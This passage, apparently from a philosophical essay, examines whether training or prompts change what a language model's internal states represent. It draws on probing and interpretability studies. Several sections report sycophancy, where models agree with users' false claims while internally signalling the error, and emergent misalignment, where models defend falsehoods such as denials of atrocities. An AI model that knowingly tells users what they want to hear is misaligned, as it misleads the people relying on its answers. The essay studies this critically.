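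The team also replaced the activity at layer 32 with activity from a run without the opinion, which reduced agreement by 36%. This result does little to locate the cause of the agreement, because layer 32 is the model's last layer and replacing its activity is almost the same as replacing the answer.

The layer scores measure which option the model is preparing to choose, so these results don't show that the user's opinion stops the model from representing the correct answer. The model could represent the user's answer as wrong without preparing to choose a different one. Preference optimization can't fully explain the results, since the seven models included OPT and Pythia, which had only been pretrained. Pretraining might contribute to the effect because, in ordinary text, the answer that follows "I believe the right answer is B" may well be B.

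In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) searched twelve models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for a signal that the user is wrong. The study focused on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. In each model, the heads that responded most to whether a statement was true overlapped by 40% to 87% with those that responded most to whether the user's opinion was right. These shared heads carried an error signal even when the model agreed with the user.

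Silencing the shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The signal had therefore been in use, restraining the model's agreement, and was masked when the model agreed anyway. Because accuracy held steady without these heads, they can't be the only place where the model tracks the truth. In the largest models, silencing the heads no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to duplicated mechanisms.

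Pandey also compared two Llama models with the same base weights and different post-training. The newer one agreed with wrong users about a tenth as often, but the shared heads persisted. In a more controlled experiment, direct preference optimization against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, while a probe for the error signal worked about as well as before. Preference training can therefore change how much the signal affects a model's answers without rewriting the signal. But all this training rewarded disagreement with false claims, so it did not favor damaging the signal. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes detect sycophantic lies less well in chat models, so training toward agreement may not leave the signal equally intact.

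### Agreement as misplaced trust

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose that a sycophantic model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight, rather than agreeing in order to please, as the word "sycophancy" suggests. They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions the models could answer correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer.

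The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user, and they did so more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

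Models that resisted users also tended to resist good evidence. Averaged over correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and a credible source 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. In smaller open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

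On this explanation, an internal state that shifts toward Sydney after a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital can still have the function of tracking the capital. The state has responded to bad evidence. The result would be a false belief, but no training stage would have changed what the state represents.

The private-grader result doesn't rule out a role for approval in the model's training, because preference optimization could have produced a habit of deferring that no longer depends on who is watching. Shapira and colleagues' explanation also needs to be reconciled with Pandey's error signal. The signal should fade if the model has been fully persuaded, but if it persists while the model agrees, some other part of the network is giving the user's claim more weight. Both could happen, in different models or on different questions in the same model.

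### Separating the facts from people's opinions

To find out whether training has given a model a false belief or changed what its states represent, researchers would have to vary the facts and people's opinions independently. Suppose raters who think Sydney is Australia's capital have trained a model until one of its states marks "Sydney is the capital" as true. The researchers make two copies of the model and train each copy on a different set of new documents.

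The first copy receives reliable records showing that Canberra is the capital, along with reports that the raters still think it is Sydney. The second receives no new information about Australia, only reports that the raters now say "Canberra" because someone paid them to. The reports mention the payment because an honest change of mind would itself be evidence that Canberra is the capital.

| What the new documents report | If the state tracks the capital | If it tracks the raters' opinion |
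|---|---|---|
| New evidence for Canberra, same opinion | It comes to favor Canberra | It still favors Sydney |
| No new evidence, new opinion | It still favors Sydney | It comes to favor Canberra |

The researchers would have to measure the state itself and check that it still influences the model's answers in the usual way. Otherwise they might only be seeing the model learn which answer to give.

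Researchers could also test a subject that the training with raters never covered. Suppose the same raters think that Toronto is the capital of Canada, and the model could infer this from pretraining. If the state had come to track the raters' opinions in general, it should also mark their mistake about Canada as true. If the model had only learned a false belief about Australia, the state should mark claims about Canada's capital as it did before.

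The experiments on implanted facts come closest to these tests, but their results are ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues count the document-trained models' resistance to argument as belief depth, but a state that no evidence could change would track the facts poorly. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single false fact in the usual way made it worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones. This broader damage does not show that the model had begun to track anyone's opinion instead of the facts.

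## Whether adaptation within a prompt gives states new content

A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change. Suppose a prompt pairs Nigeria with Lagos, Turkey with Istanbul and Brazil with São Paulo, then names Australia and leaves a blank. Each of these cities is the largest in its country and none is the capital, so the answer that fits the pattern is "Sydney". An internal state that favors Sydney might misrepresent it as the capital or correctly represent it as the largest city. If the state represents Sydney as the largest city, the prompt seems to have given the state its content, although no selection took place between the prompt and the answer, or at least none that changed the weights.

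### The argument from implicit optimization

Coelho Mollo and Millière think prompts can give a model's internal states content about the world. They treat pretraining as *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. Predicting text involves many small tasks, such as completing a phrase, recalling a fact or following an argument, and a network trained on enough of them can learn a new one from examples. On this view, training is an outer loop that adjusts the weights. Each *forward pass*, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, contains an inner loop that fits the network's activity to the task. If the inner loop works by optimization, it favors activity that serves the task, much as training favors useful weights.

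Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of Patel and Pavlick's color-word prompt, in which the right answer for "cyan" is 0, 100, 100, the amounts of red, green and blue. Since the answer depends on what cyan looks like, they suggest that the inner loop can have an aim that concerns the world.

The evidence for an inner loop comes mainly from small networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sequences, each of which followed a rule that the network had to infer. They proposed that the network fits a small model of the sequence by reducing the error

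L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ)²

where sₜ is the item at position t, Φ is the small model's parameter, and the sum covers the pairs seen so far. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, in which each number is double the last. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, on its way to 2. The prediction for the next number rises from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, on its way to 8.

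The team proved that one layer of a simplified network can carry out such a step with suitable weights. Their trained networks also showed signs of the mechanism, such as early layers that copied the previous item alongside the current one, as the theory requires. Φ exists only in the network's activity, in what the team calls its short-term memory.

It is less clear that language models learn in context by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) examined the hand-constructed weights in an earlier paper from von Oswald's group, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). At the size of LLaMA-7B, that construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real model's matrices are far less sparse. A gradient step on a batch of examples also gives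 the same result in any order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) adds that untrained networks did as well as pretrained ones on the similarity measures that earlier work had used as evidence.

The philosophical argument requires a process that keeps activity because it succeeds at the task, though this process need not be gradient descent. A network might instead recognize a familiar kind of task and use a procedure that training had already built. The prompt would then determine which existing ability the network uses, without selecting for a new one.

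Even a real inner loop can fit only the examples it receives. If the user had swapped the numbers for red and green, the activity that fit the swapped list would have succeeded. Tracking real colors succeeds on the color prompt only because the person who wrote it got the colors right, and the same difficulty arises with raters.

### Nothing outlasts the conversation

Selected-effect functions explain why something, such as a heart or a synapse, still exists. But the activity that a list of colors in a prompt produces doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model. The activity hasn't been copied and hasn't outlasted any alternatives.

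A defender could reply that the activity lasts for the length of the conversation, and that a short history may be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something similar for Swamp LLM, a chance duplicate of a trained model. They hold that its states would begin to gain functions with even brief fine-tuning.

This reply has the odd consequence that some of Swamp LLM's states would acquire content during its first prompt with examples. Swamp LLM could fit a color list as well as any trained model, and on this reply, fitting the list creates functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they deny content to Swamp LLM only "at the moment of creation". But a training history would then matter much less than their account suggests, because any prompt with examples could replace part of it.

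### The chameleon's new color

In Millikan's theory, a state can have a new function without a selection history of its own. *Biofunctions* (Millikan 2002) illustrates this with a chameleon. Selection favored the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in the animal's skin because it matched the skin to the background. The mechanism's function is *relational*, since its job is to produce a match rather than any particular color. It has the *adapted function* of turning the skin brown only while the chameleon sits on something brown. The brown skin has the *derived function* of hiding the chameleon. On a background that none of its ancestors ever sat on, the chameleon's color may be completely new and still have this function.

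In *Flap-necked chameleons change colour to match their background*, real chameleons matched some colors, especially yellow, but not patterns. Earlier research had found that chameleons change color mainly to signal to one another and control their temperature. But the argument needs only some mechanism with a relational function, and learning provides many. For example, a sea otter pup learns to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state whose derived function is to get it to collect and eat sea urchins. A pup whose mother prefers abalone acquires a state with a different function.

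In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff says that a product has a derived function F₂ if three conditions hold: its producer has the functions F₁ and F₂, the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁, and it made the product in roughly the way that has normally allowed it to perform F₁. For the chameleon, F₁ is matching the background and F₂ is hiding the animal. The word "roughly" allows for error, because a belief-forming mechanism that goes slightly wrong still produces a belief, though a false one.

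Garson complains that derived functions are roundabout. Roloff replies that they add nothing to the theory, because they only redescribe a relational function in a particular setting. Derived functions also have an advantage here. In Garson's theory, a thing can have a function through retention only if it has itself gone through repeated selection, whereas a derived function requires repeated selection only of the mechanism that produces the thing.

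### Which training stage the new content comes from

Pretraining text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats, so training plausibly favored mechanisms that find the pattern in a text and continue it. Such a mechanism has the relational function of producing a state that fits whatever pattern the prompt contains. If the prompt pairs Nigeria with Lagos, Turkey with Istanbul and Brazil with São Paulo, the mechanism's adapted function is to produce a state that picks out a country's largest city. When the next country is Australia, that state's derived function is to lead to the answer "Sydney". If the network instead treats the list as one of capitals and answers "Canberra", the mechanism has failed to perform its function, even though Canberra is Australia's capital.

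On this account, the prompt gives a state new content, but only because an earlier training stage selected the mechanism that adapts. Swamp LLM gets no content from a prompt, because nothing selected its mechanism. A prompt also cannot remove a truth-directed function that training established. The function a prompt adds lapses when the conversation ends, and the weights behind the trained function do not change.

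The conflict between training stages then becomes a question about the mechanism's function. Suppose a user lists the same three cities under the heading "Capitals" by mistake. A mechanism that pretraining selected for continuing the document should produce a state that favors Sydney, because someone who made the mistake three times will probably make it again. If preference optimization has since reshaped the mechanism to give users what they need, its function may be to produce a state that favors Canberra. The prompt is the same in both cases, so whether "Sydney" is an error depends only on how the mechanism was trained.

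### What a prompt cannot add

Dalla Riva proves a limit on what prompts can do when a model's weights stay fixed. Let F(c, w) be the model's prediction when it receives the prompt c together with some text that gives evidence about the world state w. The model can separate two world states if there is any prompt c for which

F(c, w₁) ≠ F(c, w₂)

Dalla Riva shows that adapting to a prompt never enlarges the set of pairs of world states a model can separate, because that set already contains every pair that any possible prompt could separate. The weights alone determine which pairs those are. If the model's predictions never differ between two world states, no examples, instructions or written-out reasoning will make them differ. Further training might, because it changes F.

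The result is nearly true by definition, and it leaves room for new content. Training fixes the range of distinctions a model can make, but a prompt can require one that the model never needed in training. Dalla Riva allows for this by separating what a model can distinguish under some prompt from what it distinguishes in the contexts that appeared in training.

The theorem still allows a model to learn new information from its prompt. If the prompt reports that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, the model can respond to that report. The theorem rules out only a prompt making a frozen model sensitive to a difference that the model would ignore under every prompt. Because the theorem concerns predictions, it cannot establish what any particular internal state is about.

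### When a conversation reverses a truth probe

Experiments can show whether a prompt changes the internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones. If the pattern starts to mark a false claim as true, the prompt may have changed what the pattern represents. The pattern may also represent the same thing as before, with the model now judging the claim true. Or it may mark what is true within a story or for a character.

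Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each of the two answers and recorded its states as it processed the answer. They trained a probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and measured

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. The margin is positive when the probe favors the facts and negative when it favors the falsehoods.

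In a first test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. After two examples the margin turned negative, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe had probably learned which answer suited the conversation, which is normally the factual one, so the reversal is not good evidence that the model had changed how it represented facts such as whether sound travels in a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that also had to find the factual answer on opposite day.

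They then put one of two ready-made conversations into the model's prompt, as though the model had taken part in it. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

| Questions | Accuracy with an empty prompt | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
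| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The new probe's margin also stayed positive for general facts but turned negative for the topic of the conversation. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. The chakra questions are the clearer test, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are more open to dispute.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the conversation had persuaded the model, although these results alone would fit that explanation. The experiment used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung depending on which side was speaking. Each turn added only one message to the same shared history, so a model that was weighing the evidence would have little reason to reverse its judgment every time.

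Stories changed the probe's margin much less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved it, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more. The probe therefore did not simply follow whatever the prompt described. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states adapt to the role it is playing. The pattern the probe detects would then mark what is true according to the current speaker, and a story would have little effect because the assistant who answers questions afterward is no longer telling it.

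On this reading, the pattern's content need not have changed during the conversation. Its function could be relational: to match the speaker's views, as a chameleon's skin matches its background. But this reading also casts some doubt on probes trained on ordinary prompts. An assistant's views mostly agree with the facts, so a probe trained on its answers could be tracking either the views or the facts.

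The team tested only a few conversations. They also read the states after the answer was already in place, so they could not show that these states produce the model's answers. The effect depended on model size too. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma behaved much like the largest one, but the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers compared characters that come from a prompt with those from training. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a probe that tracks only the facts should treat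 them alike, while one that tracks the character's opinions should separate them.

When a prompt described a character, the model identified itself as that person every time. For all 15 characters, the probe then scored the character's false beliefs as more true than other falsehoods, but the shift was too small to place those beliefs among the true statements. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers gave a similar result.

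Two heavier kinds of training went further. *Open Character Training* uses direct preference optimization to instill a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then fine-tunes the model on the character's reflections about itself. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general; it is not role-play. In the table, a shift of 0 means the false claims scored as they did before training, and a shift of 1 would equal the full distance between typical false and typical true statements.

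| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the middle column, the researchers made the model assert the claim, then asked whether it was sure, saying that many experts disagreed. The value of 0.28 is for the claims that shifted most, which denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them. Neutral claims hardly shifted.

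The prompted and lightly fine-tuned models seem to represent what Darwin would say while still treating most of it as false. Their imitation of him was also shallow. The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while still in character, though the real Darwin would presumably have maintained his belief in the aether.

Open Character Training and emergent misalignment look more like changes in what the model judges true. Open Character Training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But the shifts fall well short of 1, and the misaligned model defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% versus 35%), which a false belief alone would not explain.

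The truth direction moved after both kinds of training, but this is poor evidence that the states had come to represent something else. The direction's cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 on average after Open Character Training, yet Open Character Training changed the verdicts less. After emergent misalignment, the original probe also detected at least as large a shift as a retrained probe did.

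It is still unclear why a conversation reversed the probe's output in Gemma while a character prompt barely changed it in Llama. Lampinen and colleagues read the model's states at its own answer, whereas the role-play researchers read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the role-play results hardly changed when the researchers moved the statement into the model's turn. The prompt's content may matter more. The chakra conversation presented the model as having already made claims about chakras at length, while the Darwin prompt only described a character. Slocum and colleagues also found that probes classified a false claim as true when the prompt contained detailed arguments for it. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns, then apply both probes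 to the same statements.
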